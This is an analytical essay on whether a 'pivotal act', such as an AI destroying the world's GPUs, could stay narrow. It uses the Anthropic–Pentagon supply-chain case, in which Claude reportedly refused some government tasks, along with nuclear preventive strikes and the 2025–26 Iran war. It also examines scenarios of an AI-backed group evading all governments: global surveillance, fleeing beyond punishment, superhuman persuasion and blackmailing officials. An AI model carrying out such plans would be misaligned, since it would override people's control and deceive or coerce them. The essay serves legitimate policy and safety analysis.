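### Chips with a suspected switch and a model with a conscience

Nobody has carried out a pivotal act, so evidence on how governments treat an unused ability has to come from smaller cases.

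In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, over the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's allegation that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and "remotely shut down the technology". Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. The regulator objected to the possibility that someone in another country could shut down the chips, though it did not allege that anyone had.

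It is hard to know how much of this was fear. A commenter under Schneier's post quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who doubted there was a deliberate backdoor because the announcement gave so little detail. Other readers doubted that a remote shutdown would work in a data centre cut off from outside networks. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States over chips and was promoting its own manufacturers, so it had reasons to make the accusation whether or not its officials believed it. The case shows at least that they thought a foreign ability to switch off chips in China was a respectable reason to complain. In the GPU example, that ability would clearly exist, and buying from a different supplier would give no protection.

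The other case is more informative about good intentions. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. When the talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", as the Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depended on what the company did, not why.

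Anthropic kept some influence over its own product. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the court accepted the Pentagon's finding that the software was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. On this reasoning, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the government could treat an ordinary software supplier as a risk because the supplier can cut off customers who don't pay.

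The judges considered Anthropic's willingness as well as its ability. They described the company as "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training, a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, and noted that Claude had already refused some tasks from government users. According to a passage of the opinion in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, the alarm began when an Anthropic executive raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas military mission, and the Pentagon and one of its contractors started to doubt that the software would keep working.

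Whoever carried out a pivotal act would have shown that they were both willing and able to override every chip owner on Earth for reasons of conscience. A government might admire those reasons and still not want its army or economy to depend on that actor's conscience agreeing with the government's own next time.

The analogy has serious limits. This was a contract dispute under a procurement law, and the Pentagon responded by ceasing to be a customer, not by seizing anything. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that it kept using Claude for a time after the designation, which does not suggest panic. The fear may also have been partly a pretext. In August, a federal court in California had struck down a parallel designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The National Law Review explains that the law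 in that case required the threat to come from an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covered "any person". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

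### How states live with other people's power

An unused ability to attack is not enough to make states fight, or they would be at war almost constantly. France has nuclear weapons that could destroy London, and British governments do not treat this as a crisis. Russia and the United States have each been able to destroy the other for decades. Someone who expects observers to tolerate a narrow pivotal act can fairly ask why they should treat the AI behind it differently.

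A shared danger is much of the reason allies are not alarmed by each other's power. Jervis notes that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed. A government that feared uncontrolled AI as much as Britain and France feared Germany, and that trusted whoever could carry out the act to fear it too, might be relieved to learn that somebody could stop it. But it would have to reach that view before the chips fail. A government that regarded its own AI projects as safe and valuable would see only their loss.

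Rivals can also tolerate each other's power because it does not make either of them invulnerable. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could protect its cities from nuclear attack, but each could hide enough missiles to retaliate after being hit. Jervis argues that this removed the pressure to strike first in a crisis, and that each side could ignore most of what the other built as long as its own retaliatory force was safe. A state that becomes invulnerable by outgrowing the others is harder to tolerate, because they have little left with which to punish it for bad behaviour.

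The GPU example might alarm governments less because it leaves every nuclear arsenal intact. The ability to destroy data centres at known locations does not prove an ability to find missile submarines hidden in the ocean. If governments believed that their submarines were still safe, they might see whoever carried out the act as one more dangerous power that they could deter. But deterrence would require something to retaliate against, such as a state's cities. A company has only the country it is in, whose government may not control it.

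Yudkowsky's answer to the arrest objection requires the team to persuade governments that its AI can melt things other than GPUs, so that they don't send soldiers. But nuclear powers will feel secure only if the team also persuades them that the AI can't melt their deterrent. The team could try to convey both messages, but governments would have only its word that the ability was limited in this way.

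The author might do better by actually limiting what it could reach. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened sites, because a government that doesn't fear losing its missiles has less reason to fire them early. An author could likewise help other countries defend what they most feared losing. Jervis supports the general idea but warns that the other side may use such protection to shield hostile activities, which in this case would mean rebuilding data centres behind the new defences. To keep the halt in place, the author must be able to reach new AI hardware wherever anyone builds it, so any protection it offers other countries from its AI must exclude computing. A government that accepted this exception would have to trust the author not to widen it.

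## Whether the act can stay narrow

The GPU example covers only the day the chips are ruined. Their owners would start ordering replacements the next day. How much further whoever carried out the act would have to go depends on how soon the replacements arrived and what people could do without them.

### How much time one strike would buy

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. The H100 is a data-centre processor that Nvidia launched in 2022. The paper also estimates that this stock tripled during 2025, which means two-thirds of the computing power was less than a year old.

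Suppose the chips failed but the factories that make them survived. If the factories repeated the previous year's output, they would replace the whole stock in eighteen months. If output kept growing fast enough to triple the stock every year, which is roughly what Epoch AI expected for 2026, they would replace it in less than eight months. After t years, they would have produced S(3^t − 1) of new computing power, where S is the size of the destroyed stock. That equals S when 3^t = 2, so t is about 0.63.

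Bankruptcies or broken supply chains might slow the rebuilding, and governments afraid of falling behind might pay to speed it up. Because the act is narrow, the empty data centres would still have their power lines, cooling and staff, which would make rebuilding easier. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* does not count a delay of a few years as a pivotal act, so by that standard a single strike would not be one.

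Researchers could also carry on with ordinary processors (CPUs), which can run the same software much more slowly. In *All of snimu's Comments + Replies*, the commenters snimu and gwern disagreed about how much this matters. snimu pointed out that CPUs could already run models that were state of the art less than ten years earlier, with little loss of accuracy, and called destroying the GPUs a stalling tactic. gwern put the advantage of GPUs at about twentyfold. The cost of training a given model had been halving every 16 months, so even at that pace CPUs would need at least five years to catch up. gwern expected it to take decades, because much of the past improvement came from GPUs themselves and the cheap experiments they allowed.

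gwern has the better of this argument as far as training new models goes. But models that companies had already trained would survive on storage disks, and running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. The halt would do less about a dangerous AI that already existed.

Limiting the act to "all GPUs and nothing else" would miss some AI chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. At the end of 2025, a single Amazon campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, held Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. An act that destroyed only GPUs would ruin consumer graphics cards and leave that campus running. To cover the campus, the author would have to define the targets by what a chip can do, and many consumer devices can do a little of the same work. A stranger would then find it much harder to infer the act's limit from the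 damage.

Chip designers would adapt as well. In the discussion that followed the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, one participant expected them to work out which features the author's machines used to identify AI chips and to build one the machines would not recognise. Another replied that anyone who could carry out the first strike could also make whatever further moves were necessary. That is probably true, but the act would then not be limited to the first strike.

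### What a lasting halt would require

Yudkowsky had more than a single strike in mind. In the same discussion, he counted the GPU example as pivotal only if the machines also stopped anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, so that the halt lasted until somebody lifted it. In a later comment, he set the limit at clusters of four. The act also included whatever it took to withstand the governments and interest groups that would try to shut down whoever carried it out or build hidden clusters. This answers the rebuilding objection, but whoever carried out the act would have to keep working at it for years.

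Someone would have to find the new hardware. Large clusters are conspicuous today because they use so much power. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would together draw more than 10 gigawatts. People who knew about the ban would build smaller clusters and hide them better, and a government would presumably rebuild on military sites, where foreigners cannot look. Even if the act's author honestly searched only for chips, it would need the same access as a spy, and officials could not know what else it had seen. Even a discreet search would become known the first time the author destroyed a secret cluster. The owners would then know that somebody could see inside their most closely guarded buildings, and a nuclear power would have to reconsider how well it had hidden its missiles.

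Later strikes would also look different from the first. An author can present the first as an emergency measure against a danger few people had understood. By the fifth, the targets would be governments and companies that had heard the rule and rejected it, so the author would be punishing disobedience. The rule would also have to expand, perhaps from GPUs to AI chips in general, then to large groups of CPUs, then to chip factories. Each extension might be necessary, but an author seeking power gradually could make the same extensions in the same order and give the same reasons.

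Whoever carried out the act would also need protection from reprisals. In an online discussion of "AGI Ruin", a reader objected that people would regard burning the GPUs as extreme terrorism, jail the team and rebuild. Someone defending the idea said that if Iceland did it, for example, the country would need a way to stop others from bombing its AI project and a way to keep destroying new GPUs. As a proof of concept, the defender imagined an AI that built machinery to move itself and the team to the Moon before melting anything, though this was probably more than safety required.

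Governments tolerate each other's power partly because they could punish its misuse. Moving to the Moon would harm nobody, but governments would see a group put itself beyond punishment just before destroying their property. A less exotic defence, such as a shield over Iceland, would raise the same worry.

The author could signal good intentions most convincingly by destroying its own AI hardware. Years of enforcement would also rule this out, because the author would need its AI to search the world and outwit chip designers. Observers would therefore have to judge the intentions of most authors capable of a lasting halt without this evidence.

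*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) started from the problem of defence and arrived at measures at least as drastic. Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The remaining options included forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that would not let people correct them, and building a massive defence system. If Byrnes is right, the difficulty comes from the task of protecting the world from AGI, and choosing a better target than GPUs would not remove it.

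### "Every government on Earth"

The bluntest version of the enforcement argument appears in the comments under Critch's 2022 post against pivotal act intentions. One commenter had argued that a unilateral act, despite its problems, is far easier to bring about than joint action by the major governments. Another, who writes as interstice, asked what the team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs.

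Every government would now consider the team its enemy, interstice wrote, and would destroy it unless it could defend itself militarily. Countries would then rebuild their chip factories in a more combative world, with more reason to race. The team would therefore need an AI able to defeat every army. To keep society from collapsing, it would probably also have to become the government, take over the existing governments, or persuade them to go along. An AI that could do all this safely, interstice thought, would not be much easier to create than a fully aligned one, although the appeal of a pivotal act was that a more limited AI would be enough.

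The commenter who replied conceded that melting the GPUs would not be a pivotal act by itself, because the team would also need some way to prevent new ones from being made. But the commenter argued that the team would not necessarily need an army, since a pivotal act need not anger governments. An AGI might use propaganda, for example, or release tiny machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and otherwise do very little. The commenter offered these examples to show that different kinds of act were possible, not as good plans.

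interstice took the concession as confirmation. Any act worthy of the name would turn the team into an "AGI-powered world government", and the propaganda plan was no exception. As for the tiny machines, people would find ways around their definition of a GPU. If pivotal acts were workable, interstice added, somebody ought to be able to describe a good one. MIRI might be keeping one secret, but an outsider had to allow for the possibility that its researchers were deluding themselves.

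Interstice's argument begins by assuming that the act would be seen as aggression. Some governments might already fear AI enough to welcome it, and the argument gives no reason to rule this out. The last step also goes too far, since enforcing one prohibition would not require collecting taxes or running courts. But the middle of the argument holds. Whoever carried out the act would have the final say over every government on one subject, including what its army and intelligence services may use, and no government would have agreed to that. Officials could object to this even if they didn't consider it a world government.

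The tiny machines deserve more attention than they got in the thread because they might ease the commitment problem. If the author could not alter the machines after release, it could not widen the rule later, and anyone who stole the AI would not control the machines. But the author also could not respond when designers found a way around the rule, and nobody could lift the halt once advanced AI was safe. An author who could still update the machines could solve both problems, but could also direct them at other targets.

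A fixed rule might still last long enough. gwern, who also assumed that Yudkowsky meant lasting destruction, thought that people limited to hardware outside the machines' definition of a GPU would need a long time to build an AGI. gwern also thought that demanding safety for a billion years was too strict to be useful. But a government would meanwhile have foreign machines on its territory that it could not remove, and it would have to trust whoever deployed them that they would never do anything except destroy GPUs.

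### How much a minimal act would destroy in 2026

The target has grown much larger since Yudkowsky chose GPUs for the example in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew by about 70% a year. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Disabling the chips would thus destroy equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars, most of it less than two years old.

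Most of the direct loss would fall on a few American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The act would affect every country, but the US government would have more reason than most to treat it as an attack on national wealth.

Much of this hardware has little to do with the projects that worry Yudkowsky. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI says the rest likely went to smaller developers, image and sound generation, biology, robotics and social media recommendation systems. Destroying all of this hardware looks excessive for an act meant to do only what is needed to stop dangerous AI projects.

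Sparing some chips is difficult because chips move easily from one use to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. If the act's author left the advertising industry its chips, it would destroy less but have to do more monitoring to make sure that nobody rented them to train a dangerous AI.

People who own no chips would lose services. OpenAI alone serves around one billion users, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, while demand grew especially fast for AI that writes code and carries out tasks. Yudkowsky's imagined machines were supposed to leave vital infrastructure alone. By 2026 that condition may be hard to meet while targeting the chips, because some of that infrastructure runs on them.

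Observers can infer little about the actor's motives from the size of the loss, since a benign actor and a power-seeker would both cause it. But a larger loss gives more people a grievance and weakens any claim that the act does minimal harm. Waiting makes both problems worse. If the stock of computing power triples in both 2026 and 2027, the same act would destroy nine times as much at the end of 2027 as at the end of 2025, even if the list of targets were no longer than before.

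### Acts that would break less

Rob Bensinger has suggested a pivotal act without mass destruction of property. An AGI would build whole-brain emulations, detailed simulations of particular people's brains, and the group carrying out the act would run thousands of very fast copies of its best thinkers. Bensinger thought this might make it realistic to track AGI progress around the world and intervene locally, in a more "surgical" way, before anything dangerous happened. A commenter on Critch's post raised the standard objection that anyone able to run human minds this way would already have AI beyond the human level, so the emulations would come too late.

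Even if the interventions came in time, the author would need to know much more than in the GPU example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 1,000 AI projects, of which 10 are dangerous, and that the author judges each kind correctly 99% of the time. On average it would stop 9.9 dangerous projects and 9.9 harmless ones, so half its interventions would be against people who had endangered nobody. If its errors were independent, it would still have about a 10% chance of missing at least one dangerous project, and a single missed project might kill everyone.

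The author could intervene more readily. If it caught 99.9% of the dangerous projects but wrongly stopped 5% of the others, the chance of missing at least one dangerous project would fall to 1%. It would also shut down about 50 harmless projects to stop 10 dangerous ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, it would need to know what researchers are doing with their chips as well as where the chips are. A surgical act would therefore rely on surveillance of research instead of destruction.

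As with any selective act, outsiders would find it hard to recognise this one's limits. To explain them, whoever carried out the act might have to publish what made a project dangerous, and other people could use that explanation to build the same thing. Most governments and companies would lose nothing on the first day, which is an advantage over the GPU example. But they would have to accept secret judgements by a small group that could think far faster than they could. At the speed in Arbital's example, the emulated researchers would do about 27 years of thinking in a day.

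Some proposed acts involve no force, at least if they go well. One participant in a later discussion objected that "ending a risk period" by having an AI carry out a few concrete tasks means using physical force to impose one's will on others. Another replied that the pivotal acts they usually thought about did not involve physically interfering with anyone. In their version, an aligned AGI would help create emulations of researchers, who would then build an AI that acted on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. That AI would use superhuman persuasion to convince the world not to build dangerous systems, without deception or anything like mind control.

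This plan could still require force, because its proponent accepted that the AI would have to stop anyone who was about to destroy the world. The proponent hoped that a large enough lead and good enough arguments would prevent that situation. However, the proponent no longer thought AI-enabled pivotal acts were the best way forward, and preferred international agreements to ban dangerous technology.

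Persuasion on that scale would also be hard to judge from outside. If a government changed its policy after talking to an AI much cleverer than its officials, its neighbours could not tell whether the officials had heard a good argument or fallen for a trick. The officials' assurances would not help much, since successful manipulation would leave them equally convinced. Two commenters under Critch's post compared pivotal acts to viruses. One imagined a harmless virus that made people more willing to ban dangerous virus research. The other thought a closer comparison was a harmless virus that made everybody immune to all other viruses. Most people would probably object much more to the first, because it changes their opinions.

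Someone planning a pivotal act could also focus on the few people who control AI development. One commenter on pivotal acts wrote that if a few decision-makers in the American and Chinese governments, and perhaps in some chip and software companies, truly believed in the danger, they could negotiate a slowdown in hardware. Convincing them openly would destroy nothing and require no surveillance. But it would leave the decision to them, and it is closer to the gradual effort by many institutions that Critch recommends in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* than to a pivotal act.

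An author that could not convince them might blackmail them or arrange for more agreeable people to replace them. This could stop the dangerous projects without destroying any chips, and few people outside the affected offices might notice. It would also be a more direct attack on a country's political independence than melting its GPUs. If the operation became known, governments everywhere would have to ask which of their own officials the author had already blackmailed or installed.

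## How limited strikes and sabotage by states have been received

Preventive strikes on nuclear programmes are the closest historical precedents for a minimal pivotal act such as destroying the world's AI chips. Governments have several times destroyed nuclear facilities in another country to stop it from building a weapon it did not yet have. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. In the best-known peacetime cases, the attacker hit only the nuclear programme.

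### Four attacks on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel announced the raid the next day and said it would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. The aircraft hit a single site, before the reactor held any fuel that could have spread radioactive material. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*, which strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter.

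Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, but its scientists switched to pursuing a bomb by secretly enriching uranium. Inspectors learned how far they had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. *Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, lists two studies by Dan Reiter and Richard Betts that dispute the raid's reputation as a success.

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. The United States later said it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, and in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018. Its officials had reasoned that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would find it easier not to retaliate if nobody forced him to admit what he had lost. Assad called the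 target a disused military building, had the site cleared and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council passed no resolution.

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. It spread to computers in many countries but is known to have done physical damage only at Natanz. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted to it. Iran's president conceded that software had caused trouble in a limited number of centrifuges. Iran replaced about 1,000 machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks, and some took these to be revenge. Iran denied involvement.

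The American strikes of June 2025 are the only one of the four cases in which the attacker explained the limits of its attack at length. Israel had been bombing Iran for nine days when American aircraft and a submarine hit three nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, within about half an hour. The next morning, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the operation had not targeted Iranian troops or the Iranian people and was not about regime change. When a reporter asked about the risk of a long war, he answered that the scope had been "intentionally limited", while American capabilities were "nearly unlimited".

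Someone who had melted the world's GPUs would want to give assurances much like Hegseth's. Restraint impresses people only if they believe that the attacker could have done more. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, helped to convince them of this at the same press conference by describing 125 aircraft, a decoy flight over the Pacific and bombers that Iran apparently never saw. Iranian officials who believed him had learned that their air defences were useless, whatever they thought of Hegseth's assurances.

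| | Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Stuxnet, Iran, c. 2009–10 | Three sites in Iran, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | Keep Iraq from getting a bomb | None until 2018 | None | Destroy or badly damage the nuclear programme |
| Scope | One reactor, before fuelling | One building | Centrifuges at one plant | Three nuclear sites, during a wider Israeli campaign |
| Claimed? | Yes, the next day | After more than ten years | Never officially | Yes, within hours |
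| Target's description | Aggression | Raid on a disused military building | Limited technical trouble, later a hostile attack | Aggression and illegal force |
| Third parties | Unanimous condemnation | Mostly silence | Little official reaction | Divided |
| Retaliation | None at the time | None | Possibly cyberattacks, which Iran denied | 14 missiles at one American base, with notice |
| The programme afterwards | Continued in secret by another route | No known attempt to rebuild | Recovered quickly | Badly damaged, then hidden from inspectors |

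Silence helped in Syria because both governments wanted it. Disabling GPUs would be hard to keep quiet, since billions of people would notice the missing services and the owners would have to explain large losses to their shareholders. Someone who acted anonymously might avoid arrest for a while, but nobody would have told observers where the act was going to stop.

### Condemnation and retaliation

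The attack on Osirak drew unanimous condemnation but no retaliation at the time. Stuxnet drew little public protest but may have led to years of cyberattacks. Governments condemn and retaliate for different reasons, so neither is a good predictor of the other.

Security Council resolutions are a particularly poor guide, because the five permanent members can veto them. The 1981 resolution against Israel passed because the United States chose not to veto it. After the June 2025 strikes, Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft that condemned attacks on Iran's nuclear sites without naming the United States or Israel. RTÉ (2025) reported that the United States would probably oppose even that draft. A company that destroyed the world's GPUs would have no veto, and all five permanent members would be among its victims.

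Delegates' speeches are more informative than their votes. The United Nations' *United States Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Facilities Marks 'Perilous Turn'* summarizes the Security Council's emergency meeting on 22 June 2025. Iran's delegate called the strikes "blatant aggression", and Pakistan's called them a clear breach of international law. Russia's delegate recalled that the United States had justified invading Iraq in 2003 with claims about weapons that turned out not to exist, and said no sensible colleague would believe the Americans again. Israel's delegate thanked the United States for removing the greatest threat to the free world. Britain and France avoided judging the strikes. Britain stressed that it had taken no part and called for de-escalation, and France asked Iran not to retaliate.

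None of the critics in that summary gave the United States credit for hitting only three sites. Sierra Leone's delegate objected that the Council had not authorised the strikes and that the United States had not clearly invoked self-defence against an imminent attack. Iraq's delegate feared the precedent and the risk of radiation. Others complained that the strikes had interrupted negotiations. An attacker could answer the objection about radiation by doing less damage, but the objections about authorisation and precedent would apply even to a strike on a single building.

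Iran's response gives more reason to think that limiting a strike matters. On 23 June, it fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iran's security council called the American strikes "aggressive and insolent" but said Iran had used as many missiles as the Americans had used bombs, according to The New Arab's *Iran fires missiles at US base in Qatar*. Fortune (2025) reported that Iran said it chose the base because it was away from populated areas. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) reported that American and partner forces shot down 13 of the 14 missiles and let the other pass harmlessly, and described the attack as largely symbolic. Michigan Public (2025) reported that President Trump thanked Iran for the early notice. A senior Iranian official confirmed a ceasefire the same day.

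At the press conference, Caine had said that American bombers dropped 14 of their largest bombs. Because the attack was small and countable, Iran could match it exactly, tell its public that it had answered, and stop. An attack on everything would have given Iran no number to match. Iran's response fits Schelling's theory of limited war, in which enemies settle on boundaries that both can recognise.

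Iran also had more ordinary reasons for restraint. Trump had threatened far greater force if it retaliated, Israel had spent ten days destroying Iranian missile launchers, and Iran's air defences had failed. Iran plainly still thought the strikes were aggression, so its mild response shows at most that it did not think they were worth a bigger war.

The other targets were weak or distracted too. Iraq was at war with Iran, and Syria could not have won a war against Israel. None of them had nuclear weapons. The act in the GPU example would hit the United States, China, Russia and every other major power on the same day, including all the nuclear-armed ones. They could retaliate together, in ways that Iraq, Syria and Iran could not, and there would be no unaffected great power to urge calm. The act could also be gentler than these raids, since it need not kill anyone. No historical case shows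 how the strongest states would react to a harmless but humiliating loss that they all suffered at once.

### From three sites to a wider war

On 28 February 2026, about eight months after the limited strikes of June 2025, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (Associated Press, 2026) gives Trump's address in full. He recalled 47 years of Iranian hostility, discussed the nuclear programme and then listed much larger aims than in June. He said American forces would destroy Iran's missiles and the industry that made them, annihilate its navy and stop its allied militias from destabilising the region. He told Iranian soldiers and police to lay down their weapons or face certain death, and urged ordinary Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was over.

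The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days later, Hegseth, who had denied in June that the mission was about regime change, said this was "not a so-called regime change war, but the regime sure did change", according to OPB's *Hegseth* (2026). Jervis warned that peaceful promises may fail because minds change and new leaders take over. In this case, the same president and defence secretary were in office throughout.

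Trump has presented the second campaign as following from the first. In an April speech, published in the White House's *President Trump Delivers Powerful Primetime Address on Operation Epic Fury* (2026), he said that Iran had responded to the June strikes by trying to rebuild its programme "at a totally different location". His account fits the pattern expected of a GPU ban, in which owners rebuild out of sight and the attacker must either give up or go further. In Iran, going further meant attacking the government and the armed forces that might protect a new programme.

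Outsiders could not check whether Iran was rebuilding, partly because of the first strike. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). They stopped work when the bombing began, and at the end of June the agency decided to withdraw them all for safety reasons. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. According to an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections would resume, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, on the day the IAEA's governing board adopted a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium.

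By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any site bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared one day before the Israeli bombing began, and did not know exactly where it was. It had lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% that a bomb requires. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi had said in October that there was no sign Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Trump's claim was about a different location, which nobody can inspect, so Grossi's statement does not refute it. Iran said it would let inspectors return to the damaged sites only after its conditions had been met and the war had ended for good.

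Third parties' complaints also shifted, and a year after the strikes many governments were censuring Iran for what it was hiding. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for failing to meet its inspection obligations. Whoever had melted the world's GPUs might hope for similar help against anyone who rebuilt in secret, but only from governments that had come to accept the ban.

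Iran's response to the second campaign went far beyond the 14 missiles. It fired on Israel and on American bases across the Gulf, hit targets in neighbouring countries and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Ceasefires in April and June 2026 broke down. The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* reports that on the campaign's first day, Iran's delegate told the Security Council that the United States and Israel had explicitly made regime change their aim.

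The contrast between the two responses is the best available evidence that a target cares how narrow an attack is. The same attackers struck the same target eight months apart, and the wider attack met far fiercer resistance. A government that expects to survive has much more to lose by escalating than one whose enemies have just killed its leader and called for an uprising. The comparison is rough, because Iran had new leaders and had seen its earlier restraint followed by a bigger attack.

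That sequence makes it harder to believe that the next strike presented as narrow will stay narrow. Russia's delegate responded to the June strikes by citing the invasion of Iraq, and a government that is told "this is not about regime change" in future will be able to cite Iran. The danger to the target is the same whether American leaders hid their aims in June or formed them later.

A narrow strike does not always lead to war. Israel did not go on to attack Iraq's government after bombing Osirak, or try to overthrow Assad after its 2007 raid in Syria. The 2026 war also had causes besides the June strikes, including Iran's missiles, its killing of protesters that winter and Israeli pressure for a joint attack. But attackers seem to have been most likely to keep their aims limited when they believed one strike had achieved them. Ending AI development everywhere would take years of enforcement,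 so in that respect the GPU example is closer to Iran than to Syria.

### Attacks on data centres

The same war included attacks on data centres, which a GPU ban would target. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company. Several Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts work for the American military there. AWS did not comment on that claim.

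The disruption seems to have stayed local, as the Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) noted, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions. In the GPU example, customers would have no other region to move to. But MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that a facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had lost their data permanently. OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a vast new data centre complex in Abu Dhabi, although officials had announced it as the first tenant. Factories might replace destroyed chips within months, but companies may wait much longer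 to install new ones somewhere an enemy has already hit.

Iran had tried to explain its limits beforehand, telling the Security Council on 28 February that it would strike only American bases and assets and would not target the sovereignty or interests of its Gulf neighbours. The neighbours rejected the distinction. Bahrain's delegate said at the same meeting that it had never expected such "wanton aggression". According to Ata's *UAE summons Iranian Ambassador, delivers note of protest over Iran’s terrorist attacks*, the Emirati foreign ministry summoned Iran's ambassador on 2 March to protest against what it called terrorist attacks and a blatant violation of sovereignty, and the minister rejected any justification from Iran. After further attacks in May, according to WAM's *UAE strongly condemns renewed unprovoked Iranian aggression using missiles, drones* (2026), the ministry condemned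 an "unacceptable act of aggression" and reserved the right to respond. The Emirates and Bahrain later attacked Iran themselves.

None of these statements mentions data centres. The Emirati protest of 2 March lists homes, airports, ports and "service facilities". Iran was hitting many kinds of target at once, so nobody can say how the Emirates would have responded if only the two Amazon buildings had been lost. But the ministry objected to an attack on Emirati territory, even though some of the property belonged to an American company. A GPU ban would likewise give both the owner's government and the host's a complaint wherever a company keeps its chips abroad.

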